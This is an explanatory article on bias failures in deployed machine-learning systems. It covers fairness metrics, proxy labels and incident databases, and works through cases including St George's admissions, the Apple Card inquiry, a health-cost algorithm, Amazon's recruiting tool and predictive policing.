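# Bias and fairness failures in deployed machine-learning systems: the cases, their causes and the remedies

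## What a bias failure is, and the terms needed to describe one

A bias failure is a case in which a machine-learning system, in use or on sale, treats or serves some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Google's photo app, for example, labelled Black people as "gorillas", and police arrested Robert Williams, a Black American, for a crime he had not committed after face-recognition software misidentified him. Birhane's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Algorithmic Bias*, counts both among the scandals that brought the subject to wide public attention. It defines algorithmic bias more broadly, to include any difference in performance between groups. A difference is a bias failure only if there is no good reason for it, and much of the difficulty in judging a case is deciding whether there is one.

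### From past examples to a decision

Developers build a machine-learning system by running a program that finds patterns in past examples, rather than by writing out rules, and then apply the resulting model to new cases. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates the steps with a lender that gathers records of past borrowers' income, occupation, debts, and whether they repaid. The last item is the label, the recorded answer that the model is meant to predict. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come as close as possible to the labels. Out of 1,000 records, the developers might use 600 for training and 100 to choose between versions of the model, and hold back 300 to test the final one.

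The finished model gives each new applicant a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for the risk of default. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the lender refuses the loan or a clerk reviews the application. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), treats this choice as a matter of how bad each kind of error is. Its chapter *Classification* shows that a threshold of one half produces the fewest errors if the score is the true probability of default. A lender who thinks it worse to refuse a good borrower than to make a bad loan should set the threshold higher.

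A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one. Lenders have no record of creditworthiness, for example, so they use a credit score or repayment history instead. A label can be a poor proxy, as arrests are for crime when police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. An input can also be a proxy for group membership, as a postcode can for race. Deleting the race or sex column therefore does little, because a model trained without it can make essentially the same predictions as one trained with it. When Barocas and colleagues wrote, for example, visitors to pinterest.com in the United States were slightly more likely to be women. One visit is very weak evidence of a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such clues, and together they can identify it fairly well.

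Suppose the lender tests its model on 2,000 borrowers from two groups, lending to all of them regardless of score and then counting who defaulted. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, then defaulted | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but repaid | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, but defaulted | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, and repaid | 400 | 760 |
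| Base rate | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 20% (200 of 1,000) |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| False negative rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 20% (40 of 200) |
| Positive predictive value | 80% (400 of 500) | 80% (160 of 200) |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome, here default, occurred. The false positive rate is the share of people who repaid whom the model flagged. The false negative rate is the share of people who defaulted whom the model did not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who defaulted.

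In both groups, four out of five flagged people default, so the lender can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in each. But a reliable borrower in group A can correctly object that the model was four times as likely to flag them as an equally reliable borrower in group B.

An error rate in a report of a bias failure depends on its denominator, so readers should check which one the writer used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, which is otherwise careful, defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait. The usual denominator is everyone who lacks the trait. With the encyclopedia's definition, the rate in the table is 20% for both groups, so the gap found with the usual denominator disappears.

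An average can also hide a gap between groups. The model is correct for 86% of all 2,000 borrowers, but for 80% of group A and 92% of group B. Notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the overall error rate as the false positive rate times the share of people without the trait, plus the false negative rate times the share with it. Two groups with the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate can therefore still differ in overall accuracy, if their base rates differ and the false positive rate does not equal the false negative rate.

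### When a gap is unfair

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in errors or outcomes, such as the gap between 20% and 5%. Whether that gap is unfair depends partly on what the lender does with a flag. If flagged applicants lose the loan, most of the harm from the model's mistakes falls on reliable borrowers in group A. If the lender instead offers them free debt advice, it is hard to see who has a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score the risk of reoffending. The tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, which seems unfair if a high score leads to jail and much less so if it leads to helpful services.

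Philosophers disagree about how much a statistic can show about fairness. According to the encyclopedia, Hedden holds that a fair score must carry the same evidential weight in every group. Hellman compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, but treats a difference only as a sign of possible unfairness, because the ratio changes with the base rate even when the decision-maker gives both errors equal weight. In the table, the ratio is one to one in both groups, so Hellman's measure would give no sign of unfairness even though the false positive rates differ fourfold. Barocas and colleagues conclude that no statistical criterion is enough to show that a system is fair, and that a blatantly unfair system can still satisfy one. In practice, a disparity is best treated as a reason to investigate its causes and consequences.

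"Bias" has two meanings. To a statistician, it is systematic error. A scale that reads two kilos heavy for everyone is biased in this sense, but it wrongs nobody. The other meaning is discrimination, which Barocas and colleagues describe as the wrongful consideration of group membership, where the groups concerned have a history of unjustified bad treatment. A system can discriminate without any statistical bias. *Bias does not equal bias* (Lopez, 2021) examines a scoring system that the Austrian public employment service announced in 2018 to sort job-seekers by their predicted chances of finding work. The system deducted points for the entry "Gender: Female", and people with the lowest predicted chances were to lose access to some of the service's support. If women in Austria do find work less easily, the deduction may be statistically accurate.

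Lopez uses the term "societal bias" for data that accurately record an unequal society, and separates it from data that misdescribe people because of inequality. Better measurement could in principle correct the misdescription, but societal bias can only be remedied by changing how the institution uses the system or by not using it. Lopez decides which differences matter by looking to anti-discrimination law, which in Austria protects gender but not education. This gives a definite answer, but one that varies by country.

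### What people lose

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms they describe into five types. Most bias failures involve at least one of the following three.

Allocative harm is the loss of an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan, housing or medical care. It is usually the easiest kind of harm to count. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for some of its users. One study that Shelby and colleagues cite found that speech recognition got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Users whose words are misrecognized can still use the product, but they have to repeat themselves or change how they talk to get what other customers get without effort. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group. The "gorillas" label demeaned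 the people in the photographs, even though it took no money or opportunity from anyone.

The types of harm overlap. Speech recognition errors that are only irritating at home can keep someone from getting a job when an employer uses the software on video applications. Wrongful arrest is hard to classify. Shelby and colleagues list it among harms to political and civic institutions, which are part of their category of societal harm. (The fifth type, interpersonal harm, includes stalking and loss of privacy.) But if face-recognition software makes more false matches for one group than another, the harm begins as a difference in quality of service.

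### St George's Hospital Medical School

An allocative case from 1980s London illustrates most of these terms. It predates modern machine learning but works on the same principle. Geoffrey Franglen, who worked at St George's Hospital Medical School, studied how colleagues graded applicants and wrote a program to do the same, hoping to save labour and make selection more consistent. Franglen kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90 to 95% correlation with the selection panel's, according to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted in the AI Incident Database. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth.

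The label here was the panel's past grading, a proxy for merit, and surname and birthplace were proxies for race. The program matched that label very well. No test of accuracy would have exposed the fault, because the label itself included the selectors' prejudices.

A chance encounter exposed it. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an open office door in November 1986, while a senior lecturer at the school, and finding a junior administrator, William Evans, working on applications. Collier asked Evans to change one applicant's sex and ethnicity and leave everything else the same. The applicant scored 19 as "male/Caucasian", which meant an interview, and 37 as "female/non Caucasian", which meant rejection. Because both entries changed at once, the scores cannot show how much each contributed, but Evans said that the program weighed race much more heavily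 than sex.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body then responsible for such complaints. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. According to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988), the commission published its findings on 25 February 1988 and the school accepted that the allegations were proven.

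The bias lasted for years partly because the school's overall figures looked good. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, attributes this to clearing, the late round that fills leftover places after exam results. 37% of the non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Candidates whom the program had marked down got the grades and entered that way. The bias in shortlisting therefore couldn't be detected from the make-up of the student body. Checking for it required the ethnic make-up of the applicants, which nobody collected. The commission recommended adding a question about ethnicity to the application form.

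Accounts differ on who knew about the bias. In Younge's report, the school said it had no idea the program contained a racial element. Collier writes that Evans raised the problem internally in 1984 and that a manager told Evans to keep it confidential. Collier was a party to the dispute and wrote more than thirty years later, but quotes an internal memo. Lowry and Macpherson also reported in 1988 that some staff knew what the program contained and failed to report the bias. The claim of ignorance looks weak, at least for those who worked with the program.

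### Where the harm comes from

Lowry and Macpherson insisted that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. In a 1996 typology that Lopez summarises, Friedman and Nissenbaum called this pre-existing bias. It enters a system from prejudiced individuals or from society at large. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology. For example, if a database for matching organ donors shows possible recipients over several screens, those on the first screen have an advantage. Emergent bias appears only in use, when knowledge advances or when the actual users differ from those the designers had in mind. Friedman and Nissenbaum's example is a medical advice system for AIDS patients that cannot take in new discoveries.

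Friedman and Nissenbaum called a system biased only if it disadvantages people both systematically and unfairly, so an isolated error does not qualify. Lopez objects that they never say precisely what makes the grounds for a decision "unreasonable or inappropriate". Birhane reports that other critics object to the term "algorithmic bias" itself, because it is abstract and makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical accident. The St George's case gives this complaint some support, since Collier's explanation of the program is simply that many of the staff were racist and sexist.

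Three categories are too coarse for someone who has to repair a system. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imagined colleagues. A medical researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The model had too few examples of women who had heart attacks, so it improves when the researcher adds more of their records and retrains it. A co-worker has a hiring model that rarely rates women as suitable, and also adds many more women to the data, but sees no change. That model's labels were ratings by people who marked women down, so the added data only repeated their judgement.

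The published version of their framework, from 2021, names seven points at which harm can enter, and more than one can apply to the same system:

- Historical bias: the data are accurate, but the world they record is one that a system should not reproduce. Models of word meaning trained on news text tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men.
- Representation bias: the training examples include too few of some of the people whom the system will meet.
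- Measurement bias: a label or input is a poor proxy, or a worse proxy for one group than for another, as with arrests and crime.
- Aggregation bias: developers fit one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. A general language tool may read a local rapper's lyrics as a threat.
- Learning bias: a choice made in training widens the gap. Shrinking a model to save memory, for instance, tends to sacrifice accuracy on rarer kinds of case.
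- Evaluation bias: the test data leave people out, or a single average conceals them. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks.
- Deployment bias: people use the system for something other than what its developers built and tested it for, as when a judge uses a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

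## How to tell whether a reported case is established

Before asking which of these causes explains a case, a reader needs to know whether it happened as reported. Most bias failures become public through the press, and three catalogues collect the coverage.

### Three catalogues of incidents

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news story or other public report, and editors group the reports of one event under a numbered incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the working definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. According to the database, admission usually depends on whether someone alleges that an event meets the criteria. An entry is therefore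 evidence that somebody made an allegation in public. The editors work from press reports, legal claims and other disclosures, and often cannot find out how the system worked or how many people it harmed.

The AI Incident Database held a little over 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote. By mid-November 2026 the numbering on its front page had reached 1828, which is only a rough guide to its size.

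The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. The OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, describes it as independent of government and industry. It covers ordinary automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as harmful events. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) report that it contains more than 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports. They also devised a scheme for classifying such cases by nine main types of harm and 69 subtypes.

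The largest catalogue is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It is almost entirely automatic, and the OECD does not verify the stories. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one language model then discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and if the results differ from the event's label, the most common classification among the articles is used.

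In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The bar for entry is low. Items dated 2 December include a lawsuit over a product database and a warning from Elon Musk that AI could lead to human extinction. The monitor is also likely to list articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it can count a long-running story several times. For example, Google's "gorillas" label of 2015 appears in an entry called *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address Racial Bias*, which comes from much later coverage of how both companies had switched off gorilla recognition.

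How much of this material concerns bias depends on how one sorts it. A language model sorted 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database under a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and put 219 (22%) under "discrimination and toxicity", a heading that also covers hate speech and other toxic content. Of these, 115 (12% of all the incidents) are under the subheading for unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. The subheading for unequal performance across groups has at most 84, because it is not among the five largest subheadings and the fifth largest has 84. Bias failures therefore make up between 12% and 20% of the incidents classified.

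A human editor can group the incidents quite differently. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 into ten groups, none of them for bias. Atherton put two wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches in a group on public-sector power, and an allegation that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave in a group on economic harms.

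### Why the counts are not rates

The catalogues can't be used to calculate a rate, because none of them has a denominator, such as the number of loan applications that a model scored. The number of incidents is also an unreliable numerator, because an incident may concern one person or thousands. For example, the AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud.

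Which incidents a database records depends on who looks for them. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, reported that most people who submitted incidents were in the English-speaking world. Much of the original data came from staff at the project's partner organisations, which helps to explain why Google, Facebook and Amazon were among the companies named most often. Even so, more than half of the incidents concerned systems from much smaller organisations.

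Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. About 15 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and then worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

Trends in incident reports can also mislead. Booth (2026), in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, writes that reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which Atherton told Booth was partly due to closer media scrutiny. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute the low intake of 2022 to limits in data collection rather than a real decline, so some of the later growth is probably a recovery in data collection. Booth adds that reports of discrimination fell in 2025, but the counts alone cannot establish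 whether fewer systems discriminated or journalists had moved on to deepfakes and chatbots.

The biggest gap in the catalogues is failures that nobody notices. Anyone who sees an offensive photo label can post a screenshot, but a rejected job applicant may not know that software scored the application, let alone how it scored everyone else. One incident in Atherton's batch is an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools scored applicants in secret. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that the companies that hold the figures have little incentive to publish them, because doing so creates legal and reputational risk. The catalogues therefore probably under-count lost jobs and loans compared with insults and visible blunders, and a system's absence from them is no evidence that it is fair.

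### What each kind of evidence can prove

Judging a reported case requires going back to the original evidence, because the wording of a database entry is a poor guide to how strong the case is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1305*, on British police face recognition, has "reportedly" in its title, although the press reports behind it describe official tests that the government disclosed. Entries that rest on one person's complaint use the same word. Experts also don't always agree on what an entry shows. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers read the same reports of ten incidents and rated how severe the harm was. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

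A single complaint can establish that an error happened. If police arrest someone because of a facial-recognition match, and that person was demonstrably elsewhere at the time of the crime, the match was wrong. But one wrong match cannot show that the software makes more of them for Black people than for white people. A complaint about a score or a credit limit is weaker evidence still, because there is often no obviously correct answer to compare the figure with, and any two applicants differ in many ways besides sex or race.

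Outside researchers can establish a disparity by giving a product the same task for people from different groups and counting the errors for each group, as in the speech recognition study that Shelby and colleagues cite. If testers change only one detail of an application, they can also show that this detail caused the change in score. The result holds for the version, settings and examples tested, but a customer may run the product differently or overrule its output.

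Internal records show what happened to real people, including those who never complained. With hiring records, for instance, a researcher can count everyone the software rejected. A gap between groups can still be hard to interpret. Rejected applicants may have had fewer qualifications, so the researcher has to decide which differences to adjust for, and that choice can change the answer. Records also contain only what the organisation chose to collect, which at St George's did not include applicants' ethnicity.

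An investigator or court can often question an organisation's staff and compel it to hand over records, which few researchers can do. A finding against the organisation is usually the strongest evidence available, especially if the organisation accepts it, as St George's did. A filed lawsuit is still only an allegation, though the OECD's monitor may list it as an incident. Official findings answer legal questions, so "no violation" means only that the investigators did not find a breach of a particular law. The system may still treat some people unfairly.

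Whether the system caused the harm is a separate question. It did if the harm would not have happened without it, but Paeth and colleagues note that this is sometimes impossible to know. One of the classification schemes used with their database therefore marks each technical detail as "known" or only "potential".

### The Apple Card

A 2019 dispute over credit limits shows what a complaint and an official inquiry can each establish. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card that August, and Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions. On 7 November, the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson began complaining on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score, according to the DP Tribune. Customer service staff could not explain the difference. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that his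 limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets, PaymentsJournal reported.

Within days the bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'. The increases show only that the bank was willing to lend the women more, and are not an admission of bias. Two cases publicised because they were striking could not show whether women in general got lower limits than comparable men.

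The New York State Department of Financial Services then investigated. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), it reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. The department looked for two kinds of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex in a lending decision. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking policy leads to unequal outcomes for a protected group.

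The department used regression for the second kind. This method estimates how far outcomes differ between women and men after allowing for other recorded differences. The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also found no policy of setting lower credit limits for women. For each person who had complained to the department, the bank could explain its decision by factors such as income, debt, missed payments and credit score.

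The spouses were offered different credit limits because they shared money but not a credit record. Often only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. Lenders treat a longer and more varied repayment record as a sign of lower risk, so they may offer two people with the same household income very different limits.

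The department did criticise the bank's customer service. Cardholders initially had to wait six months before appealing against a credit limit, and few could find out the reasons for it, because federal law requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit but not why they grant a particular amount.

With so many applicants, a large gap between similar men and women would have been hard to miss, so the evidence is against the claim that the bank marked women down for being women. But the department published no details of its regression, so outsiders cannot see which characteristics it adjusted for, how large any remaining gap was, or how precise the estimate was. The data also covered only New York. Hansson lived in a state where the law treats a married couple's property as shared, which New York law does not, so the couple whose complaint started the inquiry were presumably not in the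 data.

Adjusting for a factor such as credit history can remove a gap from the results without showing that the gap is fair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank gives a credit limit of $10,000 to anyone with a long credit history and $4,000 to anyone with a short one. If 60% of men and 30% of women have long histories, the average limit is $7,600 for men and $5,800 for women. A regression that adjusts for credit history finds no gap, because men and women with the same history get the same limit. Whether the $1,800 difference is fair depends on why fewer women have long histories, which the regression does not show.

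Critics of credit scoring had made this kind of argument, mainly about race, before the Apple Card existed. The department cites the National Fair Housing Alliance, which pointed out that people with little access to ordinary banks struggle to build a good credit record. Payday lenders, for example, typically do not report loans that borrowers repay, but unpaid loans often appear in credit files. The department agreed that lawful scoring can still perpetuate past discrimination, and wrote that its finding did not show that access to credit was equal. Most people who complained about the card had good access to credit elsewhere, so the inquiry revealed little about people who did not.

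The Apple Card is an established case of a lender that could not explain its decisions to its customers, but not of unlawful sex discrimination. Whether the credit records behind those decisions were fair is still an open question.

### Questions to ask of a new report

Hansson and the regulator reached different answers partly because they made different comparisons. Five questions bring out such differences in any new report.

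- Which group did worse? A broad category can hide the people most affected. In the British face-recognition tests, false matches were especially common for Black women.
- Compared with whom? Hansson compared a wife with her husband, while the regulator compared women with men who had similar credit records. A report that adjusts for other differences should name them, so that readers can judge whether any of those differences is itself a product of unfair treatment.
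- On what measure? A system can look fair by one measure and unfair by another, as the invented lender's model did. The report should also give the number of people behind each percentage, because a gap between two groups of 20 may be chance.
- At what setting? Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error, and can widen or narrow the gap between groups. The British government acknowledged its problem with face recognition only for some settings, so it matters which ones the police used.
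- In use, or only in a test? A test shows what a product is capable of getting wrong. To show that it harmed anyone, a report also needs evidence that an organisation used that version on real people and acted on the results.

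## Choosing what the system predicts

Before training a model, a developer has to decide what it will predict. The lender in the earlier example had an easy choice, because whether a borrower repaid is close to what a lender wants to know. Hospitals, employers and police forces often want to know something that nobody records, such as how much help a patient needs, so the label has to be a proxy. If the label understates one group's need, a more accurate model will reproduce that error more closely.

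### Two groups, equally ill

Suppose an insurer has 100 places in an extra-care programme and wants to give them to the sickest of its 2,000 members. Half the members are in group A and half in group B, and the two groups are equally ill. But people in group B see doctors less often, so the insurer spends $2,300 a year on each of their chronic conditions, compared with $3,000 for group A. These numbers are invented.

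| Chronic conditions | People in each group | Yearly cost per person, group A | Yearly cost per person, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | $18,000 | $13,800 |
| 5 | 30 | $15,000 | $11,500 |
| 4 | 30 | $12,000 | $9,200 |
| 3 or fewer | 920 | up to $9,000 | up to $6,900 |

If the insurer ranks people by number of conditions, the places go to everyone with five or six conditions, 50 people from each group. If it ranks them by cost, the cut-off is $12,000, and group A gets 80 places and group B gets 20. Thirty people in group B with five conditions lose their places to thirty people in group A with four.

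This assumes that the model predicts cost perfectly. Its error rates for high cost are zero in both groups, so a report of results by group would show no problem. The problem appears only when someone compares the selected people on a second measure of illness. Those from group B have six conditions each, while those from group A average 4.9.

### Cost as a label for illness

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to help choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the software's inputs and scores as well as the patients' later health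 records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software used one year's insurance claims, without race, to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

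However, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8). This count includes only conditions that doctors had diagnosed, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and worse control of diabetes.

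This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on other barriers, including transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but their data do not show how much each contributes.

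### What a better label changes

To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then compared the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
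| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase in the share of Black patients above the cut-off, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. Starting with the commercial software's selections, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The 46.5% is an estimate of the share if the gap were closed completely, and none of the three labels came close to it.

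Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable label, since the programme is partly meant to save money. But they note that such programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost fits that purpose better than total cost. A model trained on avoidable cost selected patients who accounted for 21.5% of all avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, and it selected about 50% more Black patients. So even an insurer that cared only about money would have a reason to change the label.

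None of the three labels measures who would benefit from the programme. Some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Testing this assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the extra care.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the paper found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

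The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Together they then kept the inputs and training process but replaced cost as the label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Since only the label had changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap. The test used stored records, though, so it did not measure whether a new label made any patient healthier.

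### What happened to these tools

The paper did not name the software, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product. On 25 October 2019, the day the paper was published, New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to the company's chief executive. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. The letter was a demand, not a finding of discrimination. The researchers wrote that they hoped to introduce the improved label in a future round of development. Neither the letter nor the paper shows that hospitals ever received a corrected version.

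The problem went well beyond one company. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

In 2021 Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, reported that they had found the same bias in other settings. They had worked with dozens of organisations, and a poorly chosen label was the most common cause of bias they met. That is their own experience rather than a survey, but their examples are varied:

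- Hospitals sort emergency patients partly by how many resources each is likely to use, which depends on race and insurance as well as illness. At one hospital, the sorting system caught critical conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.
- Clinics predict which patients will miss an appointment. The label does not distinguish people who chose not to come from people who had no way of getting there.
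- Software that reads knee X-rays predicts how severe a radiologist would judge the arthritis to be, but radiologists miss some causes of knee pain that affect underserved patients.

There seems to be no public count of how many care-management tools still predict cost, so a hospital buying one has to ask.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Employers rarely have a good record of who would do a job well, but they have years of past applications. In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project based on the accounts of five people familiar with it, who spoke anonymously. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men.

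By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was treating male and female applicants for technical jobs differently. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

The shortage of women in the data, which the report gives as the cause, does not fully explain the penalty on the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. A model trained to predict whom the company hired would not learn to penalise the word, except from chance patterns in the small group of women. The penalty is easier to explain if the company had hired women at a lower rate, or if the models scored résumés by their resemblance to those of past applicants. Dastin does not report which label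 the team used. Neither hiring decisions nor resemblance measures how well someone does the job, and models trained on current employees have a similar weakness.

Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but the models might still have discriminated in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, both because of the bias and because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results.

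Accounts of how recruiters used the tool conflict. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The report gives no figures for how many applicants the tool scored or how much it marked women down. It is good evidence that Amazon built a biased model, but does not show that any woman lost a job because of it.

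### When predictions affect the next labels

In a feedback loop, a system's predictions affect which labels people record later, and those labels become part of its training data. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Amazon's old résumés existed before its software did, so the software's predictions could not have affected them.

The best-known example is predictive policing, the use of past crime records to decide where to send officers. PredPol, a product that several American police forces adopted, treats crimes rather like earthquakes, assuming that one makes others nearby more likely for a while. The label is a recorded crime. Some crimes enter the records because residents report them, but others do so only because an officer was there to see them. (Re-arrest, the usual label for testing COMPAS, also depends partly on where police look.)

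Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its predictions with estimates from census and survey data of where drug users lived. The algorithm would have disproportionately sent police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. In the version of the data that Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, the area with the most records had 609 drug incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area.

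Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if officers found extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them. In the simulation, the algorithm increasingly chose the same places. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, says in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that this second result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong.

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with a mathematical model of one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn. The urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in the first neighbourhood and a black ball for every crime on record in the second. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that colour.

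Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls for the first neighbourhood and 40 black balls for the second, and an officer has a 10% chance per day of finding a crime in either. If the officer spends 600 of the next 1,000 days in the first neighbourhood and 400 in the second, the expected finds are 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. The new records seem to confirm the old ones, even though the neighbourhoods are identical. The eventual split depends on the starting records and on chance, and the system never detects that the crime rates are equal.

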